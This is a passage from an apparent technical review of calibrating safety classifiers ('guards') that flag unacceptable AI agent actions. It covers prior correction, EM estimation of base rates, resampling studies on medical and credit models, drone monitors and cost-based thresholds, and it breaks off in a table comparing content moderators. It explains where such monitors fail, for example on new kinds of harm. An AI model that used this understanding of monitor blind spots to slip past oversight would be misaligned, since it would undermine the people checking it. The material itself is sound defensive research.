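A war is much more informative than one more pair of countries at peace, so King and Zeng recommend collecting every war and a random sample of peaceful pairs, usually no more than two to five for each war. With five, the dataset would shrink from 303,814 observations to 6,252. This saves a great deal of work because lists of wars already exist. An overseer has no list of unacceptable actions and must check every action once to find them, so sampling saves work only after that, for example in a slower second review.

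A model trained on such a sample will greatly overestimate how common war is, but the error is easy to calculate. For a given pair of countries, let L be how many times likelier its features are among pairs at war than among pairs at peace. Let ȳ be the share of wars in the training sample and τ the share in the world. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds in the sample} = L\,\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}, \qquad \text{odds in the world} = L\,\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

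Choosing pairs at random within each class leaves L unchanged. Dividing the second equation by the first removes it, and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{log-odds in the world} = \text{log-odds in the sample} - \ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

This is prior correction. In logistic regression, it means subtracting the constant from the intercept and leaving every other coefficient unchanged. In a neural network with a logistic output, only the bias term in the last layer changes.

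Suppose a developer trains a guard on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions and then uses it where 0.5% of actions are unacceptable. The first factor is 0.995/0.005 = 199 and the second is 1, so the constant is ln 199, or about 5.3. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training sample. In use, the same score means odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of 4.3%.

| Score after balanced training | Odds in the sample | Probability at a base rate of 0.5% |
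|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 83% |

Most of the useful range of probabilities corresponds to balanced scores above 0.99. Few acceptable training examples score that high, so the developer has little data for checking whether a score of 0.99 should have been 0.999. After the correction, 0.99 becomes a one-in-three risk and 0.999 becomes a five-in-six risk. The correction also depends on knowing the base rate. If 1% of actions were unacceptable instead of 0.5%, the score of 0.9 would correspond to an 8.3% risk.

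Discarding common examples can make small-sample bias worse, because it leaves less data. King and Zeng simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with about 28 events and discarded up to 90% of the non-events. Even with prior correction, the bias of ordinary logistic regression grew as they discarded more. Adding their small-sample correction kept the bias close to zero. A developer with few rejections and a balanced sample may therefore need both corrections.

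### Weighting instead of shifting

Another option is to weight the training examples so that the sample matches the population's base rate. Each rare example gets the weight τ/ȳ and each common one gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). For the balanced sample and a base rate of 0.5%, these are 0.01 and 1.99, so an acceptable action counts 199 times as much as an unacceptable one. Developers who use "class weights" usually do the reverse and give rare examples more weight, as Saunders and colleagues did for two of the Atari games. This weighting makes a representative sample behave like a balanced one, so the resulting scores need prior correction.

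If the form of the model is right, weighting and prior correction both approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, and prior correction uses the data slightly more efficiently. If the form is wrong, for example because the model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, weighting does better in large samples. Weighting finds the line that best fits the full population, while prior correction starts from the line that best fits the artificial sample. King and Zeng recommend prior correction for researchers who are confident in their model and weighting for the rest. They warn that the usual standard errors are badly wrong after weighting and recommend a robust version.

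Weighting can fail for another reason in large neural networks. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out that a network that perfectly separates its training classes can reach zero loss under any weights. The weights then have almost no effect on what it learns. In that case, it makes more sense to adjust the trained network's scores, after checking their calibration on held-out data.

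### When the base rate changes during use

A base rate can also change without anyone resampling the data. In Pong, the Atari agent's catastrophes fell from 1 in 166 observations to about 1 in 100,000 as it improved. The prior odds fell by a factor of 606, so prior correction would subtract 6.4 from every log-odds. If a classifier was calibrated for the agent's early play, an action it scored at 90% would have only a 1.5% probability of being catastrophic after the agent improved. Only actions originally scored above 99.8% would still be more likely catastrophic than not.

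Prior correction doesn't change the ranking of actions, so a developer who blocks the highest-scoring 1% will block the same actions with or without it. The correction matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to block any action with a risk above 5% or to predict how many catastrophes will occur in a week.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

The developer may not know the new base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled data with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when some information is missing. Here the missing information is the true class of each new item. The procedure is short:

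1. Start with the base rate of the training data as the first guess.
2. Apply prior correction to the score of every new item, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and make this average the new guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and is calibrated on those data. It therefore gives the high score to 90% of unacceptable items and 10% of acceptable ones. Among 1,000 new items, 180 get the high score. The first guess at the base rate of unacceptable items is 50%, which leaves the scores unchanged, with an average of 24.4%. That average becomes the next guess. Correcting the original scores for a base rate of 24.4% lowers the average to 16.2%, and later rounds give 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%. The guesses converge to 10%, which is correct for this classifier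 because 100 unacceptable items would produce 90 high scores and 900 acceptable items would produce the other 90.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with neural networks trained on 500 examples of each class. When the true base rate in the new data was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average. The standard alternative, which calculates the base rate from the share of flagged items and the classifier's known error rates, estimated 18.1%. Adjusting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while using the true base rate raised it to 94.0%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, the EM estimates were 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%.

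These errors are tolerable when the base rate is 10% or 20%, but an error of a few percentage points would make an estimate useless at 0.1%. No base rate below 10% was tested. Estimating the base rate from how often a guard flags actions shows why rare classes are harder. Suppose a guard flags 90% of unacceptable actions and, according to its developer, 1% of acceptable ones. If the false alarm rate is really 1.1% and 0.1% of actions are unacceptable, the developer will estimate a base rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. EM relies on the same kind of information, so small errors in the scores of acceptable actions can distort its estimates in the same way.

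Careful human review of a random sample avoids this problem but requires many labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 actions would contain about ten unacceptable ones. If reviewers found exactly ten, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Calibration before correction

EM also assumes that the original scores were reasonably well calibrated. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested how much EM helps when they are not. They used Jev, a commercial typed decision model, which returns probabilities for a list of options that the user supplies. Jev had no training data for the tasks and therefore no training base rate, so they used its average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. They then resampled five labelled test sets to simulate changes in how common each class was.

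On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, Jev had an average expected calibration error of 0.271 under these changes. EM alone lowered it to 0.254, and recalibrating on labelled examples before applying EM lowered it to 0.071. The recalibration rescaled the scores and added a separate constant for each class, whereas prior correction changes only the constants.

Most of the improvement thus came from the labelled examples, because Jev was badly calibrated even before the class frequencies changed, with an error of 0.279 on the original test set. Its average prediction also put far too much weight on hate speech, which made up 30.9% of the examples. Iqbal and colleagues present the comparison between methods as descriptive, not as one of their planned statistical tests, but the difference is large.

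None of this involved very rare classes. The labelled set for HateXplain had 1,921 examples. If 0.1% of agent actions were unacceptable, a random sample of that size would include about two of them, too few for recalibration. A developer could instead have reviewers label more of the high-scoring actions, where most of the unacceptable ones should be. The developer must then weight each labelled action by the inverse of its chance of selection. This correction is standard in survey research, and Saerens and colleagues also recommend it when sampling depends on an item's features.

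### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. A logit is the raw score that a neural network computes for a class before converting its scores to probabilities. Menon and colleagues wanted to classify images when some classes have very few examples, and judged the classifier by its balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in each class. For a guard, the balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, however rare unacceptable actions are.

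To minimise balanced error, the average of the error rates on each class, the method subtracts from each logit the logarithm of that class's share of the training data. With two classes, this is prior correction to a base rate of 50%. If the true base rate is 0.5%, an action with a 4.3% risk of being unacceptable would get an adjusted score of 0.9. The resulting rule flags every action riskier than average. If 0.1% of actions are unacceptable, one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms.

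They also describe a version that builds the adjustment into training. The network adds the log shares to its logits when computing the loss, but not when making predictions. Its predictions then behave as if the classes were equally common. A developer who treated these scores as probabilities in deployment would overstate the risk of almost every action.

The correction restores the real base rate. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a generalised form, in which the developer replaces each class's share of the training data with the share expected in use. This is the same operation as King and Zeng's. According to the paper, the adjustment is unbiased only if the model was calibrated on its training distribution. Menon and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating a network before adjusting its logits, because neural networks often give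 poorly calibrated probabilities.

### When the classes themselves change

Every method above that corrects for a change in base rate assumes label shift. The derivation uses this assumption when it leaves L unchanged.

The way people collect rare examples can break the assumption. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients also differ from the rest of the population because they sought medical care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so a model could learn to recognise people who go to the doctor. One solution is to draw the comparison group from people who took the same test and did not have the disease, though the results then apply only to people who would take the test.

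A guard has the same problem if its unacceptable examples come from staged attacks and its acceptable ones from customers. It can learn the style of the people who wrote the attacks, much as the detectors trained on AgentDrift learned patterns in a text generator's output. It would be better to take both classes from the same stream of actions and have the same overseer judge them.

Training can create a mismatch even when the data are sound. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted a pretrained image model to datasets in which the rarest classes had fewer than 20 images. Retraining the whole model changed how it represented the rare classes, so new images of them no longer had internal features similar to those of the training images. Accuracy on rare classes fell, even with logit adjustment. On one dataset, overall accuracy was 72.9% after full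 retraining and 73.5% when they trained only a final classifier. Adjusting only about 0.1% to 2% of the parameters worked better. This is a form of overfitting, since the images had not changed, but it undermines the correction in the same way as a mismatch in the data.

New kinds of harm may be the most serious case. Suppose the guard that flags 90% of unacceptable actions and 1% of acceptable ones is used where 2% of actions are unacceptable. Half of those are of a new kind, which it flags only 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 900 of the 1,000 familiar harms, 10 of the 1,000 new ones and 980 of the 98,000 acceptable actions, or 1,890 in total. It would also flag 1,890 if only 1% of actions were unacceptable and all of them were familiar, so EM would estimate a base rate of 1%, half the true figure. The corrected probability that an unflagged action is unacceptable would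 be 0.1%, but the true share is 1.1%.

Saerens and colleagues give a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed, but the test assumes label shift and would not reveal the new harms. Comparing the scores of acceptable actions before and after deployment can show whether the acceptable class has changed, and there are plenty of these actions to compare. Finding new harms requires people to review actions that the guard did not flag. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would contain about eleven unacceptable ones, whereas the corrected scores predict one.

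## Resampling, tested on medical and financial risk models

Developers often balance a dataset before training by deleting common examples or adding rare ones. Prior correction can undo the change in base rate if each class keeps its original make-up. Random deletion preserves that make-up on average, but adding artificial rare examples may not. Most direct measurements of the effect come from models of medical and credit risk, where people act on the probabilities themselves.

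### Three ways to balance a dataset

From the overseer's record of 99,900 approvals and 100 rejections, random undersampling keeps all the rejections and 100 approvals chosen at random. Random oversampling keeps every approval and draws repeatedly from the 100 rejections until it has 99,900 rejections, so each one appears about 999 times.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new rare examples that lie between existing ones. It treats each example as a list of numbers and works as follows:

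1. Take a rare example and find its nearest neighbours among the other rare examples. Five neighbours is a common choice.
2. Pick one neighbour and calculate how its numbers differ from the example's.
3. Multiply the differences by a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Add the result to the original example.

If the example is (2, 10), the neighbour is (6, 12) and the random number is 0.25, the new example is (3, 10.5). A model should be less likely to memorise individual cases if it is trained on these new examples instead of exact copies. But some of them may be impossible, such as a patient halfway between a smoker and a non-smoker.

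### Undoing undersampling

Keeping every rare example but only a share β of the common ones multiplies the odds of the rare class by 1/β, so prior correction multiplies them by β. A score q from the trained model then becomes the probability p:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + 1 - q}$$

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) derived this version of the correction in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* and tried it on three kinds of classifier, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

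For example, a developer might keep all 100 rejections and 999 (1%) of the approvals. If the trained guard gives an action a score of 0.9, the corrected probability is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or 8.3%. An action with no distinguishing features would score 9.1%, the base rate of the reduced dataset, and the formula corrects this to 0.1%.

The same formula should work after oversampling, with β equal to one divided by the number of copies, as long as copies affect training the way new examples would. Like any prior correction, the formula does not change the model's ranking, so it cannot recover anything the model would have learned from the discarded approvals.

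### Ovarian tumours and simulated patients

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested how resampling affects logistic regression. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of cases. Their models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's size and the number of small projections in it. They trained the models on four-fifths of the data, with and without resampling, and tested them on the remaining fifth, which they did not resample.

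They summarised calibration with two numbers. The calibration intercept is the constant to add to the predicted log-odds to correct their overall level, so a negative value means the predictions are too high overall. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. It is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

Every model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. The intercept for standard logistic regression was 0.06 without resampling, and intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50 with resampling. Balancing had multiplied the odds of malignancy in the training data by 4.2, which on its own implies an intercept of −1.44. A woman with a 20% risk would therefore have received a prediction of about 50%.

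When the researchers flagged every woman with a predicted risk above 50%, the original model missed 69% of malignant tumours, while the resampled models missed between 25% and 31%. But resampling also raised the false alarm rate from 4% to between 22% and 26%, and lowering the original model's threshold to 19% had much the same effect. If doctors had referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30%, the resampled models would have done more harm than good, judged by the trade-off between missed tumours and false alarms which that threshold implies.

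Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 patients and between 3 and 24 predictors, and the outcome affected 1%, 10% or 30% of patients. Resampling never raised the median AUROC. At a base rate of 1%, the median calibration intercept after resampling was −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 expected from the change in base rate.

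Refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought nearly all the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. It could not correct the slopes, which were below 1 after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling. In the hardest scenario, undersampling left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors, and standard logistic regression did not produce stable estimates.

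Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also reject Wallace and Dahabreh's evidence for undersampling, which was that it improved the Brier score on the rare class. They argue that any method that raises the scores of rare cases improves that measure.

### Ten clinical datasets

Simulated data follow rules that the researchers chose, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (*Tipping the Balance*, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of published risk models to retrain their models, changing only the balance of the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and small neural networks. Every resampling method balanced the classes equally.

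The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a large deterioration because several original scores were below 0.04.

The detailed results also show how each method damaged the models. The table compares the intercepts of four of the models with the intercept expected from the change in base rate, calculated from each dataset's share of cases.

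| Outcome and model | Implied intercept | Undersampling: intercept | Undersampling: slope | SMOTE: intercept | SMOTE: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, automated mix of models | −3.18 | −3.51 | 1.01 | −2.04 | 0.17 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.98 | −1.47 | 0.62 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.90 | −2.05 | 0.90 |
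| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | −3.03 | −3.16 | 0.91 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

Undersampling shifted the scores almost exactly as the formula predicts in these four cases, so the formula should correct most of the error. SMOTE behaved like a simple shift only with logistic regression. With the more flexible models, it raised the scores by less than expected and made them too extreme. Applying the formula to the intensive-care model after SMOTE would replace a small overstatement of risk with a large understatement.

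One model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, ranked patients better after undersampling. It was trained on part of a collection of 3.7 million readings. Its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118 and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Andersen and colleagues suggest that removing common readings changed how the trees divided the data. They did not test whether recalibration would have corrected the probabilities while keeping the better ranking.

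### A small penalty for SMOTE in tree ensembles

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* is more favourable to SMOTE. It covers random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, including one of 1,000 credit applicants, and averages the results over ten random seeds.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
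| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

On the credit data, the ECE was 0.093 without resampling, 0.100 with SMOTE and 0.181 with undersampling. The paper concludes that SMOTE's improvement in ranking usually justifies the increase in calibration error, and that a developer can remove this increase by recalibrating. Platt scaling, the method in the last row, fits a logistic regression that converts scores into probabilities, using examples held out from training.

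The last row undermines this advice, because the improvement in AUROC disappeared along with the calibration error. The recalibrated model ranked items slightly worse than the model trained on the original data. Platt scaling preserves the order of a single model's scores, but it required setting aside 30% of the training data. In a separate control, this smaller training set accounted for about 29% of the loss in AUROC. Some of the remainder may come from pooling the predictions of several models, each with its own recalibration curve.

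The comparison also lacks a recalibrated version of the original models. The original boosted trees had an ECE of 0.082, which recalibration alone could have lowered a lot. Without that baseline, the low ECE in the last row is evidence for recalibration but not for SMOTE.

Undersampling did worst on a dataset with 34 rare examples and 70 common ones for each rare one, where it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this to the tiny training set, because a random balanced sample of the same size, about 50 examples, had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample had the same artificial base rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training set's size from that of the base rate. The change in base rate could account for the whole error, since a model that scored every item 0.41 would have an ECE of about 0.395 when only 1.4% of items are rare.

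### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers find that resampling mostly shifts the scores and that a simple correction fixes them. Besides the logistic regression results, *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* reports that corrected models generally did better than uncorrected ones in simulations and on data from a stroke trial. By contrast, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) found in simulations with several machine-learning methods that standard recalibration could not fully repair the probabilities, according to Andersen and colleagues' summary of *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*.

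Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different resampling methods together. Random undersampling leaves the rare class unchanged and thins the common class evenly, so the formula has a sound basis. SMOTE, however, changes the rare class itself. When *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* applied the formula to boosted trees after SMOTE, the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve to held-out examples, reduced it to 0.026.

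The type of model matters even after plain undersampling. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) describes models that predict wildfires in part of Alberta. Each observation covered a square of 10 by 10 kilometres on one day, and 0.06% of the training observations contained a fire. The researchers kept between 1% and 10% of the observations without fires, trained random forests and applied the formula.

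The corrected probabilities should have added up to about the same number of fires whatever the settings, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest. The total depended on how many observations the researchers kept and how many predictors each tree considered at a time. When they kept only 0.1% of the observations without fires, some random forests predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred. A guard developer would have to discard a similar share of the actions labelled acceptable to balance the overseer's record.

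The formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation where Phelps and colleagues kept 3% of the common examples, two forests had top scores of 98.4% and 95.2%, which the formula corrected to 65% and 37%. The two forests' average predictions were almost identical before the correction but differed by 4.9% afterwards. Single decision trees also overstated the rare class by up to 23% even without undersampling, which the formula does not correct. Phelps and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating random forests on data instead of using the formula.

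The number of rare cases affects ranking as well as calibration. Andersen and colleagues' dataset had fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths among 5,636 people, and undersampling lowered the AUROC of its logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65. The diabetes network had about 35,000 rare cases, and its AUROC fell by only 0.01. The cardiovascular model is a poor test of calibration, because even the version trained on the original data overstated the odds about 27-fold. Its training procedure may already have balanced the classes.

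Recalibration needs rare cases too. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* had only 34 in its whole dataset, so each recalibration set would have had about eight. That may be enough to correct the overall level of the scores, but it is hardly enough to determine the shape of a curve. If the developer with 100 rejections set aside the same share, they would have about 30 for recalibration and could no longer use those to train the guard.

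Some gains in ranking may be real. According to a summary in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues also found apparent improvements for some algorithms in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (2023), though the models often predicted too many events. But the gains are small and inconsistent, and the larger study of clinical models found none overall. Training on the original data and moving the threshold is the better default. Undersampling is defensible when the full dataset is too large to train on, provided the developer checks the corrected probabilities on data with the original base rate.

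### From tables to large neural networks

These studies used tables with at most a few hundred columns, and none fine-tuned a large language model. The upward shift after undersampling should also occur in language models, because it follows from training a model to match the frequencies in its data. The diabetes network in the table above shifted by almost exactly the predicted amount.

Oversampling is less predictable. Copying rare examples has much the same effect as giving them more weight, so Menon and colleagues' point about weights also applies, and a network that already separates its training examples perfectly may hardly respond. Andersen and colleagues used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, to predict raised ketone levels in people with type 1 diabetes. The change in base rate implied an intercept of −1.29. Undersampling gave −1.31, but oversampling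 gave +0.61, which means the oversampled model understated the risk and applying the formula would have made this worse. The dataset had only 1,768 measurements, so the exact figure is uncertain.

SMOTE does not transfer directly to text, because there is no sentence halfway between two sentences. A developer could interpolate between a network's internal representations or have a language model write new examples. Both would change the make-up of the rare class, so the formula would be no better justified than it is after SMOTE. A large pretrained model may also need fewer rare examples than a model trained from scratch, which would reduce the losses from undersampling, but these studies cannot show by how much.

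### Relabelling near misses by drones and robots

Another approach is to keep the same examples and change some of their labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on monitors for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Its main dataset came from 1,498 simulated drone flights, cut into short windows. A window was unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The training data had 76 safe windows for each unsafe one.

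Experts had also labelled some of the flights as erratic or steady. The researchers trained a network to predict these labels, then used it to find windows labelled safe in which the drone's movement was unusually erratic. They changed the labels of 1,450 of these windows to unsafe, choosing at random but favouring the most erratic. This raised the unsafe share of the training data from 1.3% to 3.4%. They trained a second network to predict safety from the drone's position and heading, and tested it on the original labels.

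Relabelling lowered this network's miss rate from 50% to 19%, while precision fell from 87% to 79%. Lowering the decision threshold could have changed both figures similarly, but it would not have raised the AUROC, which went from 0.939 to 0.972. None of 14 other methods, including SMOTE and undersampling, achieved a better balance of precision and misses than the same network trained on the original data.

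The precision figures apply to a test set in which one window in 14 was unsafe. If one window in 77 were unsafe, as in the training data, the same miss and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 39% with relabelling and 54% without it.

On a second dataset, from a four-legged robot that sometimes got stuck in a forest, the miss rate fell from 33% to 22% and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.81. The test set had only 22 unsafe windows, so each one accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the miss rate.

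Ayotunde and colleagues suggest that some of the original safe labels may have been wrong. This is unlikely for the drones, because a fixed distance determined each label. The relabelled windows look more like near misses. On average, the drone came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle in these windows, compared with 10.9 metres in the other safe ones. The experts' judgements about erratic flight therefore helped the network learn which safe windows were almost unsafe. Copying or deleting examples can't supply that information. Using the same predictions as an extra input helped much less than relabelling.

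The researchers did not measure calibration, but relabelling trains the network to give high scores to near misses as well as to flights that break the 1.5-metre rule. The undersampling formula cannot correct this, because the relabelled windows are not a random sample of either class. A developer would have to recalibrate the network on the original labels to get the probability that a drone would break the rule.

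## Costs of misses and false alarms in content moderation

Saunders and colleagues set the threshold of their Atari Blocker by trial and error. A developer who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and who trusts the classifier's probabilities, can calculate the threshold instead. Elkan (2001) described the calculation in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and recommended it over accounting for that difference during training.

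### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is unacceptable, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approving the item then costs p × c(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c(false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should flag an action when it is more than 50% likely to be unacceptable. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, so the developer should flag an action that is 98% likely to be acceptable. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

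Correct decisions often cost something too. If a human reviews every flag, a justified flag takes as much of the reviewer's time as a needless one. Elkan's general formula accounts for this by using cost differences: how much more it costs to flag an acceptable item than to approve it, and how much more it costs to approve an unacceptable item than to flag it. If a review costs 1 and approving an unacceptable item costs 100, the differences are 1 and 99, and the threshold is exactly 1%.

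The harm from an error can also differ from item to item. Wrongly approving the deletion of a production database might be 10,000 times as harmful as a needless review, which would put the threshold for that action at 0.01%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a separate threshold for each item covers such cases.

A developer who doubts the model's probabilities can instead add up the cost of errors at each candidate threshold on held-out data and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This requires only that the model rank items well, but the result is noisy when few held-out items are unacceptable. If there are 20 such items and a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, catching one by luck changes the total as much as 100 false alarms.

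### Weighting the examples instead

Many classifiers flag whatever they consider more likely unacceptable than not. To make such a classifier respect the costs, a developer can change the training data. Elkan proved that to make a built-in threshold p₀ act like a desired threshold p*, the developer should multiply the number or weight of acceptable examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

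When p₀ is 50%, the second factor is 1 and the first is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, each acceptable example gets a weight of 0.01. Giving each unacceptable example a weight of 100 instead has the same effect.

The weights multiply every item's odds by 100. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly therefore turns a true risk q into a score of 100q/(100q + 1 − q), which is above 50% exactly when q is above 1/101. An item with a 2% risk scores 67% and an item with a 0.5% risk scores 33%, so only the first is flagged, as with a 1% threshold on the true risks. If the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, weighting and moving the threshold lead to the same decisions. The weighted scores still need prior correction before they can be used as probabilities.

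Elkan advised training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold, because rebalancing the classes has little effect on Bayesian classifiers or decision trees. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the class frequencies changes only their estimate of the base rate. Decision trees choose much the same splits whatever the balance of classes. But when one class is rare, pruning can reduce a tree to a single node that approves everything, so Elkan preferred unpruned trees with smoothed probabilities.

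Keeping costs out of training also helps when the costs are uncertain or differ between products, because the same predicted probabilities can be used with several thresholds. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* shows that log loss is the expected cost of errors under a particular assumption about how uncertain the costs are.

### When weighting changes the decisions

Elkan's arguments do not apply to models that cannot represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) showed in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that applying a threshold to an ordinary model is then not optimal, even with unlimited data, and that the best model depends on the cost ratio.

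Suppose there are three kinds of action, and a very simple model can divide them into only two groups, with one score for each.

| Kind of action | Number | Unacceptable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| Unusual | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Alarming | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model separates the alarming actions from the rest. The other 99,000 actions all score 0.27%, so a 1% threshold approves both the unusual and the routine ones. The model misses 270 unacceptable actions and raises 400 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, these errors are together as bad as 27,400 false alarms.

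If unacceptable examples have a weight of 100, the loss is lowest when the model separates the routine actions from the rest. It then flags the unusual and alarming actions, with 90 misses and 9,220 false alarms, for a total cost of 18,220. A model with three scores would reach the same total by using the threshold, without weights.

Large networks can make much finer distinctions, and there is evidence against using weighting to train them. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on chest x-rays and on everyday objects, counting errors on one chosen class 99 times as heavily as errors on the others. They compared these networks with ones trained without weights, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards using the formula above. They judged both groups by the weighted loss, which only the first group had been trained to minimise.

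The networks trained without weights did better on average in every task. For pneumonia, which made up 0.3% of the training data, their weighted loss was 0.749, 7% lower than the 0.805 of the networks trained with weights. The reductions in the other tasks ranged from 1.4% to 27%. Their final classifications were better or about equally good, but the differences were smaller. Without the adjustment, the unweighted networks did worse than the weighted ones.

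Autor and colleagues explain this by how much the loss falls when the network learns to distinguish risks. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for an item with a 10% risk and 99% for an item with a 50% risk. Telling the two apart barely lowers the loss, so training does little to teach the network the difference. They acknowledge that weighting can help the network learn such differences at extreme probabilities. The best weighted predictions for risks of 0.1% and 2% are 9% and 67%, and a guard with a 1% threshold must tell these two risks apart. The x-ray results therefore may not carry over to guards. Training without weights is still the better default for a large model, but weighting is worth testing on a small one.

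### Choosing between moderators

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used the costs of misses and false alarms to choose between language models as content moderators. The benchmark contains about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, and roughly half of the items are harmful. Hu had six general-purpose open models and four guard models classify each item as one to flag or not, and added three more models for reference.

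Hu summarises the cost of a moderator as

$$R = (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate} + \pi\lambda \times \text{miss rate}$$

Here π is the base rate of harmful content, and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. R is the average cost per item, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1.

Of the six general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost over most of the range that Hu considered, but OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content was harmful. Raising λ to 10 favoured models with low miss rates. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest cost only when harmful content was common and misses were costly.

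Qwen2.5-32B had a false alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%. OLMo-2-7B had a lower false alarm rate, 9.8%, but missed 54.1% of harmful items. If 1% of 100,000 items were harmful, Qwen would raise 8,712 more false alarms than OLMo and catch 454 more harmful items, which is about 19 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Qwen is therefore the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 19 false alarms. This threshold falls to 3.7 if 5% of items are harmful and rises to 194 if 0.1% are.

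The next table shows the results of Hu's formula for these two models, GPT-4.1 mini (one of the reference models), and a moderator that approves everything.

| Moderator | False alarms | Misses | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 10 | Cost, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
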